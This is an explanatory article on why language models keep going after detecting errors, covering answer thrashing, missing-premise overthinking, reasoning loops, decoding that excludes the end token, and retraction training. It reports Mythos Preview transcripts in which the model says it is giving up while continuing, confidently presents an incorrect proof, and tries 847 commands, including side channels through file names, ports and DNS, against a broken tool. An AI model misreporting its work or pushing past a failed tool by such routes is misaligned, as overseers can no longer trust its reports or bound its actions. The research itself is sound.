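A toy model with three numbers per vector shows what the output layer does with such a state. The numbers stand for "emoji", "sea creature" and "horse", and the hidden state is (1, 1, 1). To score a token, the output layer takes the dot product of the token's row and the hidden state: it multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results.

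| Token | Row in the output matrix | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical fish emoji | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Horse emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| The word "sea" | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |

Without the last row, softmax gives the fish and the horse 42% each and "sea" 16%. The software draws one of them, most likely a fish or a horse. (Some emoji take several tokens, in which case the matching happens piece by piece.)

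Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, which a stop signal could use. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 12 and 11 would give the same 42%, 42% and 16%. A probability of 42% therefore does not measure how well the best token fits the hidden state. The probabilities must add up to one, and no entry in the vocabulary automatically gains probability when nothing fits. The model can begin an apology or produce the end token only if the hidden state already gives those tokens a high score, and nothing about representing "seahorse emoji" would raise their scores.

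The objection comes late because the software draws the token after the last layer has finished, so nothing computed at that position can depend on which token was drawn. The token first enters the model as input at the next position. The layers can then detect the mismatch by comparing the token with the earlier hidden states, which still represent a seahorse, but the fish token is already in the prefix and can't be removed.

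Thrashing on a memorised answer is different because both sides of the conflict were available before the software drew the token. The "say 48" feature was already active and the result 24 was already in the text, so in principle a model could have detected the conflict in time. The emotion measurements from Mythos Preview suggest that the strong reaction comes with the first wrong answer rather than well before it, but they cover only emotion concepts, and a weaker signal might come earlier.

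### Retrying without an override

In these loops, the model detects the error about as explicitly as it can, since it names the wrong token in its own text. How often a model misses such an error is unknown, because a transcript counts as thrashing only if the model objects. If a model wrote a memorised 48 and never objected, that transcript would not be included in the 0.01%.

Detection also seems to have some effect, because a retraction and a new attempt follow. But it doesn't reliably lower the wrong token's score the next time the model reaches the same point, so the new attempt draws from much the same probabilities. Repeated draws can be enough if the right token has some chance of being picked. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of producing the right token and the model stopped as soon as it did, ten attempts would succeed 89% of the time. Mythos Preview's usual recovery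 could therefore come from checking and retrying, even if the memorised sequence stayed as strong as before. Opus 4.6 had only one draw in its answer box, and the transcript ends there.

A model cannot produce a seahorse emoji however many times it tries, because none exists. It can only stop or conclude that the emoji does not exist, and repeated failure is fairly good evidence that it does not. A model that keeps trying is acting as if it had picked the wrong token, when there is no right one to pick. Reasoning models similarly keep trying on some problems that have no solution.

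The occasional null answers in Mythos Preview's training come closest to stopping. Anthropic rightly counts them as task failures, but by returning an empty list the model at least withheld an answer it had repeatedly rejected, whereas Opus 4.6 submitted such an answer. An empty list is still a poor way to decline, because a program or a person could read it as meaning there were no results. A sentence saying that the model could not produce the intended output would avoid that confusion, and the model had already written many such sentences in its reasoning.

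## Reasoning models that notice an unsolvable problem and keep going

Many ordinary questions have no right answer because they leave out a necessary fact, just as the seahorse question has none because the emoji doesn't exist. A model that detects the missing fact can point it out and stop. Reasoning models often write early in their chain of thought that something is missing, but continue for thousands of tokens and give an answer anyway.

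### Removing one fact from a question

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made questions unsolvable on purpose. In their definition, such a question has exactly one valid answer with all its premises, and no longer has exactly one when a premise is missing. They built four sets:

- Formulas. A program generated 50 expressions with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b).
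- SVAMP, a set of primary-school word problems. The researchers attached the question from one problem to the story of another and kept 300 mismatched pairs. One story about cookies ends by asking how many pencils someone has.
- GSM8K, a set of harder school problems. They deleted one number from each of 582 problems and checked by hand that nobody could still solve them.
- MATH 500, a set of competition problems. They picked 58 and removed one premise from each.

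*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) uses maths problems that are unsolvable because they have a missing fact, ambiguous information, unrealistic conditions or no question at all.

Fan and colleagues compared seven reasoning models with five models that had no reasoning training. All twelve have since been superseded. GPT-4o read the last two paragraphs of each response and judged whether the model had declined to answer. The table shows some of the results for GSM8K, where each unsolvable question is paired with its solvable original.

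| Model | Reasoning model | Tokens, intact question | Tokens, fact missing | Declined, fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | No | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | No | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | Yes | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

Most reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a fact was missing. Models without reasoning training wrote slightly less than usual and declined to answer more often, though o1, a reasoning model, did as well as the best of them. The models without reasoning training still answered about half of the unsolvable questions. Their advantage also shrank on the competition problems, where GPT-4o declined 15.4% of the time and o1 declined 30.8%. Gemma-2-27B, which has no reasoning training, declined 38.5% of the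 unsolvable competition problems, but also 11.5% of the intact ones.

To find out whether the reasoning models had noticed the gap, the researchers had GPT-4o check each paragraph of the reasoning for doubts that the problem could be solved. DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt in 95.5% of its GSM8K responses, on average at the second step, but declined to answer only 16.5% of the questions. The distilled model expressed doubt in 83.3% of its responses and declined to answer 24.6% of the questions.

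The bar for detection was low, since a paragraph counted if it raised the possibility that the answer depended on some unspecified condition. GPT-4o's verdicts also varied enough that the researchers repeated each check three times. The published rates cover only unsolvable questions, so they don't show how often the models raise the same doubt about solvable ones. Word counts give some evidence that the responses differ. DeepSeek-R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 45 times per response when a fact was missing and about four times when the question was intact.

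### The price of a book

In one of the altered questions, Kyle bought last year's best-selling book for $19.50, and the model has to find its original price. GPT-4o replied that it needed to know the discount and offered to calculate the price if the user provided that.

DeepSeek-R1 first guessed that the book had been on sale. In its second paragraph it noted that the question gave no discount, and two paragraphs later it wrote that the price could not be determined without more information. It then considered assuming a discount, perhaps 25%. It also considered whether an earlier question had given the discount, whether this was a trick question, and whether the $19.50 included sales tax. After more than 30 paragraphs it settled on a 25% discount, divided 19.50 by 0.75 and gave $26 as the original price.

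The 25% was probably not a pure guess, because the sentence removed from the original GSM8K question gives a discount of 25%. The answer to the intact question is therefore $26. The model may have seen that question in training, and a memorised answer would have made it easier to continue.

DeepSeek-R1's reply did describe the discount as an assumption, but it presented $26 as the price without making it conditional on that assumption. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) lists conditional answers among the acceptable responses to a missing premise, along with asking for the information and abstaining. A conditional answer here would have been "If the discount was 25%, the price was $26."

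### Replications in 2026

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured detection and abstention separately on maths, science, history and medical questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B recognised the missing information in 45.3% of its responses and abstained in 18.6%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognised it in 52.9% and abstained in 21.1%. Both models therefore abstained in about two in five of the cases where they recognised that information was missing.

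Those detection rates are far below the 83% to 100% that Fan and colleagues found on GSM8K. The two studies used different questions, models and standards for detection, and Gu and colleagues required explicit recognition of a gap. By that standard, the first model missed the gap in 67% of the cases where it failed to abstain, and the second in 60%. In the rest, the models recognized the gap but still didn't abstain. Gu and colleagues also tested several frontier models, which abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of the unsolvable questions.

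*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with the ordinary instruction-tuned versions. The prompt told the models that information might be missing and, if so, to abstain and stop reasoning as soon as possible. The reasoning models still abstained less reliably than they answered. In four of the six families, the ordinary versions abstained more reliably than they answered.

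The reasoning models identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning but kept writing. Across four of them, responses averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions, 20% more than the 1,055 on answerable ones. This difference is much smaller than in the 2025 study, perhaps because of the warning in the prompt. In a small experiment, 83 people took about as long on questions they couldn't answer as on those they could.

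Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the gap to reasoning training. The comparisons between paired models support that explanation but don't prove it, since two versions of a model can differ in more than one part of their training. Both 2026 studies analysed reasoning text only from open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

### 56 proofs and 847 commands

Two transcripts in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview show a much more capable model persisting in the same way. In the first, the task was to prove an algebraic inequality that was unprovable as stated. The model quickly identified the problem as underspecified but attempted a proof anyway. It wrote several times that it was stuck, and it claimed to give up while continuing to try.

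It then switched to a trivial version of the problem in which the free variables were zero, and worked through it 56 times. Finally, it confidently presented an incorrect proof. The model had detected the inconsistency early and announced several times that it was stopping, but it kept going.

In the second transcript, the model had to answer a simple question with a tool that runs computer commands, but the tool returned no output. The model tried 847 times. When ordinary commands failed, it tried to get results out through file names, network ports and the system that looks up web addresses. In one code comment, it called its approach desperate. Near the end, it wrote and rewrote an apology for being unable to answer.

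Some persistence was reasonable, because a blank result can be a passing fault. But the evidence for stopping was probably strong after the first dozen commands. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1% chance that the tool is permanently broken, and that otherwise it returns nothing half the time. After 12 blank results in a row, the chance that it is broken is about 98%. The apology would have been just as accurate at that point.

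Anthropic tracked emotion concepts in the hidden states here too. "Frustrated" peaked during the first dozen failed commands, while "desperate" rose gradually over the hundreds that followed. In the proof transcript, "desperate" rose during the failed attempts, fell when the model switched to the trivial version, and rose again when the model expressed doubt about that version.

These measurements follow the model's difficulties quite closely, but as with answer thrashing, Anthropic doesn't report a causal test. Its staff have sometimes acted on this information, using signs of negative emotion to find badly framed training tasks. The two transcripts are chosen examples, so they don't show how often such episodes happen.

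At least three causes could keep a model writing after it has detected a problem. Its training may never have rewarded it for concluding that a problem is unsolvable, its own repeated text may make further repetition more likely, and the software may block the token that would end the text.

### No reward for "unsolvable"

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* points out that reinforcement learning usually trains reasoning models on fully specified questions with answers that a program can check. Any doubt about whether such a question is solvable is mistaken, and a response that raises one can earn the reward only by answering anyway. A model could learn from this to express doubts and carry on.

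Gu and colleagues tested a different reward. Their training mixed sound and unsolvable questions and gave 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention, 0 for an unsupported or incorrect answer, and −1 for abstaining on a sound question. Let u be the chance that a question is unsolvable, and c the chance that the model answers correctly if it is sound. The average rewards are

abstaining: u − (1 − u) = 2u − 1

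answering: (1 − u)c

With c = 0.9, abstaining earns more once u exceeds about 0.66. Under the usual reward for correct answers alone, it never does.

After this training, the abstention rate rose from 18.6% to 52.7% in one model and from 21.1% to 63.6% in the other, but both still answered many of the unsolvable questions. The increase is good evidence that the usual training is part of the cause, although the experiment changed the questions as well as the reward.

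Fan and colleagues put more weight on length. They suggest that reinforcement learning places too few limits on long reasoning, and that other models pick up the habit when trained on the resulting responses. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no reasoning training, on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the unsolvable formulas. It began to write longer responses, especially when a fact was missing, and abstained less often. DeepSeek-R1 had declined to answer only 6% of those formulas, so nearly all of the 50 examples probably showed a long search that ended in an answer.

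### Text that leads to its own repetition

A reasoning model can also get stuck in a loop, repeating the same passage until it reaches its length limit. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from AIME, an American school maths contest, at several temperatures. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

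All the models looped at low temperature, and smaller ones usually looped more. At temperature zero, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen looped in 76% of responses and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a "teacher" model, looped far more than their teachers. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses and its teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4%. A distilled model that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so the researchers attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

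They show how such an error can favour repetition. Suppose a teacher takes a useful next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. The student has learned that a useful step belongs here, but can't tell which of five candidates is right. The best it can do in training is divide the 70% equally, so each candidate gets 14% while restating the fact keeps 30%. At temperature zero, the student restates the fact, faces the same choice and restates it again.

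At a higher temperature, the model escapes the loop and tries one of the five steps 70% of the time, but it picks the right one only 14% of the time, which is no better than chance. In the AIME tests too, the students' responses were still longer than the teacher's at high temperature, even though most loops had disappeared.

A loop can also include a detected error. In one problem about numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, reached a contradiction and restarted its analysis. It then repeated the mistake and the contradiction several times. This resembles answer thrashing, but across a whole argument. The researchers attribute such cases to persistent errors, in which a small bias toward one option tends to return whenever the model reaches a similar decision point. Each copy of a passage then raises the model's confidence in the next.

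The prefix does not make a loop inevitable. On another problem, the researchers cut off the student's text just before its final loop and had the teacher, QwQ-32B, continue it at temperature zero, and the teacher made progress.

### A surge of "But" and "Wait"

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks chosen because they tend to cause loops, such as long division to many decimal places and logical paradoxes. It distinguishes loops of repeated digits from loops of repeated statements. Digit loops occurred in every type of model. Statement loops occurred in at most 3% of responses from models without reasoning training, but in 4% to 45% of those from the open reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both older commercial models, had statement loops in 0.3% of responses with thinking switched on.

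The paper finds no clear link between looping and model size, which seems to conflict with the AIME results. In the paper's data, total looping falls from 62% to 50% between the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, but stays near 30% across three sizes of Qwen3.

Statement loops often begin after the model fails to find a solution but keeps trying. The paper gives "I think I cannot solve it. But maybe I can try" as a typical phrase. Words such as "But" and "Wait" become more frequent just before the repetition begins. They also receive more attention, meaning that the model gives more weight to their hidden states when it processes later tokens. The sentences start to repeat the same few ideas before they repeat word for word.

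Duan and colleagues conclude that the surge of reflection drives the loop. Their comparison of 50 looping and 50 other responses shows that the surge comes before the loop, but being stuck could cause both. They did not remove the reflective words to see whether the loop still formed.

The hidden states give some warning as well. Duan and colleagues trained a probe to tell looping sentences from normal ones, then added up its scores during generation:

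Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here xᵢ is the probe's score for sentence i, and r is the average score in responses that don't loop. A single high score soon fades from the total, but several in a row add up. The system raises an alarm when S stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it predicted 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average more than 1,300 tokens before the repetition began. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses.

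Half of the test responses looped, far more than in ordinary use. Suppose 5% of responses loop, and the detector catches 74% of those and misfires on 24% of the rest. In 1,000 responses it would raise 37 correct alarms and 228 false ones, so only 14% of its alarms would be correct. The warning is useful for research or for triggering a closer check, but halting on it would cut off nearly a quarter of the responses that don't loop. Also, an outside program reads the signal, and the experiment doesn't show that the model itself uses it.

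### Decoding that excludes the end token

The last cause lies in the software that picks tokens. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, studied decoding methods that discard low-ranked tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a set value. If the end token never makes it into the group, the text can't end. (The "consistency" in the title means that generation is certain to end, and has nothing to do with contradictions.)

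Take a vocabulary of four tokens, with the same probabilities at every position:

| Token | Model's probability | Keep the top two | Keep the top two and the end token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.588 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.353 |
| C | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| End token | 0.05 | 0 | 0.059 |

If the software draws from all four, the text has a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, chance of still running after 100 tokens. If it keeps only the top two, the text never ends, even though the model gives the end token a 5% chance at every step. One of the paper's remedies is to always keep the end token, which brings the average length to about 17 tokens.

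The general proof works in the same way. Welleck and colleagues construct a network that always ranks the end token last but never gives it a probability below some fixed ξ > 0. Sampling from the full distribution has at most a (1 − ξ)ᵗ chance of reaching t tokens without ending, which approaches zero as t grows. Any decoding method that drops at least the lowest-ranked token never ends the text.

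This also happened in trained models. The smallest GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, failed to end 37.9% of its continuations within 500 tokens when the software always chose the most probable token. A modified version, in which the end token's probability could only rise as the text grew, ended every one. However, its perplexity on real text, a measure of prediction error, was 27.3, compared with 20.9 for the original. The modified model stops because the text has become long, so it doesn't need to detect an error.

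A reasoning model has a second end token, which closes its thinking, and the same argument applies to it. A model could raise that token's probability from 0.1% to 5% after concluding that a problem is unsolvable, but the output wouldn't show the change if the decoder kept only higher-ranked tokens.

### Separating the causes in the missing-premise results

The decoding method may have inflated some of the response lengths in the missing-premise study. Fan and colleagues always took the top-scoring token from the open models, including DeepSeek-R1, and Pipis and colleagues found the most looping with this setting. But o1 and o3-mini ran with default settings, and their responses also became two to four times as long.

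Word-for-word loops can't explain most of the extra text either. Another reasoning model in the study, s1.1-32B, mostly wrote new variations on the same doubts when a fact was missing. The average similarity between its reasoning steps was 0.50 on those questions and 0.45 on intact ones, on a scale where identical steps score 1.

The broken-tool transcript fits the reward explanation better than the other two. The model kept inventing different workarounds, so it was not simply copying its earlier text. It could also write an apology, so it had a way to decline. But Anthropic doesn't describe how it rewarded such tasks. A direct test would be to train the model with rewards for reporting the fault early, then give it the same broken tool with the decoding settings unchanged.

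## Error detection and retraction in models trained on synthetic maths problems

Researchers can change a model's training text as well as its reward. Ordinary text probably contains very few errors that the writer immediately retracts, but nobody can check every document used to train a large model. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models* by training small models from scratch on maths problems generated by a program, so they knew every text the models had seen and could add errors and retractions at any rate they chose.

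### Naming a quantity too early

The problems, called iGSM, imitate the school word problems in GSM8K. Each one describes a set of quantities, many of which depend on others, and asks for the value of one of them. Part of an example from the paper comes to this:

- Each dance studio has 17 school daypacks.
- Each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks.
- The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers.

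Each quantity in a solution gets one sentence, which names it and then calculates it. The three sentences here give p = 17, W = 13 and B = p + W = 7. The sum is 7 rather than 30 because the arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. This keeps the numbers small, so most of the difficulty lies in choosing what to calculate next.

A model can calculate a quantity only after it has calculated everything that quantity depends on. If the solution begins "Define Central High's Film Studio as", the model has named a quantity that depends on two numbers it hasn't worked out. It can't erase the name, so the solution is already wrong. Ye and colleagues found that starting on a quantity too early was the most common reasoning mistake in their models, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o made it too.

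The main model had 12 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. After training on problems with up to 15 operations, it solved 99% of new problems with 15 operations but only 78% of those with 23. A second model, trained on up to 21 operations, solved 84% of problems with 32. Nearly all the mistakes in the study therefore came from problems longer than any in the training text.

### The "regretful" hidden state

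An earlier paper in the series, Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), describes a probe that predicts whether a quantity is ready to be calculated. The researchers cut a solution off at the end of a sentence, appended the name of a quantity, and trained a linear classifier on the last layer's hidden state. They froze the model's parameters but added a small trainable adjustment to the input layer, because the shortened texts differ from the training text. The same classifier and adjustment were generally much less accurate on an untrained network, so most of the information came from the trained model.

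The probe was 99% accurate over all quantities. The model had trained only on correct solutions, and its training text contained no statements that a quantity was not ready.

The probe did worse on the model's own mistakes. Ye and colleagues say that in about 60% of them, the hidden states just after the quantity's name indicated that it could not yet be calculated. They call this pattern "regretful", a label for the probe's output rather than a claim about emotion. The probe caught 473 of 667 mistakes (71%) on problems with 23 operations, and 128 of 224 (57%) on problems with 28 operations from the harder set.

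The two accuracy figures differ because they cover different cases. The 99% figure includes many quantities that the model was never likely to name. The model's actual mistakes come disproportionately from quantities that its hidden states misjudge, which is how Ye and colleagues explain the undetected mistakes. A stop-signal has to work on the model's own mistakes, so the detailed results, which range from 57% to 77%, are the more relevant measure of detection.

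A model sometimes names a quantity and only then detects that it isn't ready to be computed. Ye and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model has to evaluate all the candidates at once before writing the name, but can afterwards process just one quantity and what it depends on. They did not test this explanation by changing the hidden states. As with the fish emoji, the name is already in the prefix by the time this check can happen.

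### Using the probe to force a retry

In ordinary generation, the models continued after a mistake even when the probe could detect it. Ye and colleagues therefore had an outside program run the probe after every sentence. If the probe indicated that the quantity wasn't ready, the program deleted the sentence and had the model generate a new one, up to ten times per solution.

Accuracy on problems with 23 operations rose from 78% to 80%. That was about two percentage points better than beam search, a standard method that keeps several candidate texts (up to 32 in this test) and favours the most probable.

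The researchers also tried a perfect detector, which was possible because the program that writes each problem can work out which quantities are ready to be computed. With the same limit of ten retries, this improved accuracy significantly more than the probe did. The new attempts were therefore often good enough, and the probe was the main weakness.

Ye and colleagues describe this as the difference between 99% and 100% detection. The probe's lower detection rate on actual mistakes is probably a better explanation. As an invented example, suppose that at a difficult step the model names a right quantity 50% of the time, a wrong one that the probe catches 30% of the time, and a wrong one that it misses 20% of the time. Redrawing until the probe raises no alarm gives a right quantity in 50 out of 70 cases, or 71%, because each redraw can produce another error that the probe misses. With a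 perfect detector and enough retries, the model would almost always reach a right quantity.

False alarms do much less harm here than they would if each one ended the answer, because the model would lose only one sentence and could usually still finish. With a 1% false-alarm rate per sentence, about 14% of correct 15-sentence solutions would contain at least one needless retry.

### Pretraining on errors followed by retractions

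Ye and colleagues changed the pretraining text so that the model would retract errors without an outside program. Before each sentence of a solution, the generator inserted an error with a fixed probability, called the retry rate. Each error was the start of a sentence about a quantity that couldn't be computed yet, followed by a retraction token. In the example above, the text might contain the start of a definition of the number of film studios, then the retraction token, then the definition of the daypacks. The token marks the retracted words as withdrawn but doesn't remove them from the prefix.

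The generator could insert several errors in a row. At a retry rate r, the average number of errors per sentence is

r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r)

This gives 0.25 at a rate of 0.2 and 1 at a rate of 0.5. The study used rates from 0.01 to 0.5. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so models with more errors in their training text trained on fewer problems. The table gives accuracy on the longest problems in each set, with the question placed at the end.

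| Retry rate in pretraining | 23 operations | 32 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no errors) | 78% | 84% |
| 0.05 | 84% | 87% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 91% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 94% |

Each figure is the best result from two training runs and two decoding settings, so small differences between neighbouring rates mean little. The overall gain is much larger than those differences, and it also appears when the question comes before the problem. On problems with 23 operations, the new training text added 16 percentage points, compared with 2 from forced retries.

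### Whether the models made more mistakes

These models made few errors, even though next-token prediction trains a model to imitate its training text, errors included. At a retry rate of 0.2, the model used the retraction token fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long problems, while a 15-sentence solution in its training text would have contained nearly four retractions. At a rate of 0.5, the model made two to four retractions per problem, compared with about 15 in a training solution of that length. The correct solutions also remained almost free of unnecessary calculations.

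The training text spreads its errors over many different quantities. If two quantities are ready to compute and eight are not, a retry rate of 0.5 gives each ready quantity a 25% chance of coming next and each of the others about 6%. Decoding that favours the most likely tokens will therefore usually pick a ready one. Ordinary sampling at temperature 1 should reproduce more of the errors, so the low error count depends partly on the decoding method.

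Ye and colleagues also tried leaving the wrong names out of the loss, so that the model wasn't trained to write them. This made little difference to accuracy, although the model made fewer retractions at the highest rate.

The models may have become more accurate by making the usual errors and retracting them, or the examples may have taught them not to name those quantities in the first place. At a rate of 0.2, accuracy rose by 14 percentage points. 0.3 retractions per problem would be enough to explain the whole gain, but they could explain very little of it if most of them followed errors that the original model would not have made. Blocking the retraction token during generation and measuring the drop in accuracy would help to separate the two explanations.

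Training a model to retract errors also requires fairly accurate labels. Ye and colleagues tested training text that was easier to produce, in which the inserted "error" was a quantity from later in the solution. Some of those quantities were ready to be computed, so the text retracted correct steps. At an error rate of 0.1, this worked about as well as real errors, with 90% accuracy on problems with 23 operations. At 0.5, accuracy fell to 61%, compared with 78% for a model trained without errors. Real errors at the same rate gave 94%, so the false labels probably caused the drop.

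### Adding retractions after pretraining

Developers usually start from an existing model, so Ye and colleagues also took the model trained on correct solutions and then trained it on the new text. They first used LoRA, a finetuning method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of extra ones. With a retry rate of 0.2, accuracy on problems with 23 operations went from 78% to between 63% and 79%, depending mainly on the number of extra parameters.

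Training all the parameters worked much better and reached 88%. But this took about 39 billion more tokens, as many as the original pretraining, and the model trained on retractions from the start reached 92%.

A small classifier was enough to detect most of the mistakes, but teaching the model to correct them took extensive retraining. Ye and colleagues conjecture that a model has to revise its internal computations to find an alternative step. They recommend including errors and retractions in pretraining and strongly discourage leaving them to finetuning. Their evidence for this comes from models that had never seen a retraction, whereas a general-purpose model has seen at least some.

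### The same objective with different text

The training objective (next-token prediction), the architecture, the number of training tokens and the way of generating text all stayed the same. Only the training text changed, and the models learned to withdraw a mistake and continue correctly. Predicting the next token therefore doesn't in itself prevent a model from interrupting a faulty step.

This supports Ye and colleagues' conjecture that ordinary models continue past their errors partly because their training text does. Their experiment shows that adding retractions to the training text is enough to change a small model's behaviour. It doesn't show how much a lack of retractions explains the behaviour of large models.

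The setting also made the task unusually easy to teach, although the models were tiny by current standards. The training text contained only one kind of error, the generator labelled every error exactly, and the problem statement always contained enough information to recognise it. Ordinary web pages have no such labels and often lack that information.

The models also always retracted to try again. Every problem had an answer, so training never required them to stop without one. Ye and colleagues did not test whether the hidden state that the probe reads triggers retractions. Intervening on that state could provide the missing evidence that it acts as a stop signal.

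### Tests on other tasks

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 apply the same idea to existing models, through finetuning or further pretraining. *RetrySQL* (Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating the experiment. It describes training OpenCoder, a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, to translate questions into SQL, a database query language. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps, and the errors were steps from later in the same solution that were inserted too early, like the iGSM errors that were easier to generate.

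Further pretraining on correct steps gave 54.7% accuracy. Adding retractions raised this to between 56.5% and 58.7%, depending on the retry rate. The gain was much smaller than in iGSM, perhaps because the researchers had only 9,135 training examples, whereas the iGSM generator could produce as many as needed.

Two other results in the study are weaker evidence. LoRA training with retractions reached at most 50.1%, but it was compared with full training on correct steps rather than LoRA training on correct steps, so either the retractions or LoRA itself could have caused the poor result. The trained model was also less confident just before a retraction than after it. Raczkowska and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned to correct itself, but the training errors were randomly chosen steps, and a model that imitates random choices will be unsure which one comes next whether or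 not it detects an error.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles, with mostly negative results. They inserted errors into a fifth of the finetuning solutions, such as 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252, followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right sum, 96,252. The models improved little or not at all at multiplication. Two gained roughly 10% on Sudoku, and the third gained nothing.

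The models learned to recognise the inserted errors. To test them on realistic ones, the researchers used mistakes from twin models trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of realistic ones. On multiplication, the Gemma model recognised 83% of inserted errors and 20% of realistic ones. The Qwen model still recognised 78% of the realistic multiplication errors but corrected only 40%, and it sometimes flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong result.

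Poorly chosen inserted errors don't easily explain this, because for multiplication the error generator could reproduce at least 95% of the realistic errors exactly. Wu and colleagues conclude that the circumstances in which an error occurs matter as well as the error itself. A random error may stand out because it appears where the model would normally have calculated correctly, whereas a realistic one appears where the model's own calculation tends to fail, and the same weakness can affect the check. The iGSM probe showed a milder version of this, with 99% accuracy overall but far lower accuracy on the model's own errors.

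*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) gives a newer example of the difference between predicting a correction and making one. A pilot experiment took two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and replaced some or all of their usual training updates with training on verified corrections. The models got better at predicting corrections they had not seen. But when they had to continue from an error, they reached the right answer less often than models with the usual training. The experiment used only 125 questions for one model and 102 for the other.

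However, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that finetuning on errors and corrections reduced a model's "blind spot" for errors in its own output by 76%. This may be because a general-purpose model already has some ability to correct errors, which finetuning can strengthen.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested 40 versions of OLMo-2, a family of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, saved at different points in ordinary pretraining. The researchers gave each version reasoning that contained an error, followed by the word "Wait", on six sets of questions in maths, code, logic and general knowledge. When the researchers had planted the errors themselves, the models explicitly acknowledged at least one in 231 of the 240 combinations of model version and question set. Models with more pretraining also recovered from more of the planted errors.

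With the models' own errors, the number fell to 154 of 240. The comparison is uneven because the researchers kept only questions that every saved version of a given size had answered wrongly. These questions were harder, and the sets were smaller, with as few as 41 questions, so the models also had fewer chances to succeed even once.

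## Error signals inside ordinary language models

The hidden states of the small models trained on synthetic maths revealed many of their mistakes, but a program had labelled every possible mistake in advance. General-purpose models make many kinds of errors, and often nobody has labelled them. Several studies from 2026 look for error signals in these models. Some also change the hidden states to test whether the model uses the information a probe can read from them.

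### Confidence that can disagree with the answer

Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 0.4. If the software always picks the more likely answer, the model writes "Sydney". A confidence signal that is just this probability will always be higher for the written answer, because the software used the same probability to choose it. Researchers who study decisions in people and animals call such a signal first-order. A second-order signal comes from a partly separate evaluation, so it can be higher for an answer the model didn't write. For example, once the answer is complete, the second evaluation might give "Sydney" 0.3 and "Canberra" 0.7.

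*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares this with recall and recognition. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

They argue that a purely first-order system cannot detect its own errors, which is true only in a narrow sense. The probability of the chosen answer can still be low, and a model could decline to answer below some threshold. In their own data, token probabilities predicted which answers were right about as well as the model's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.74. (AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, here a right answer above a wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.)

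### The newline after the answer

The main experiment used Gemma 3 27B and 7,227 trivia questions. The model answered each question and stated its confidence. A second prompt showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. Finally, the model answered the question again. The software always chose the top-scoring token, so a better second answer could not come from random sampling.

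Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model confirmed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would reject about 78 of the 245 wrong ones and 15 of the 755 right ones, so it raises few false alarms but misses most errors.

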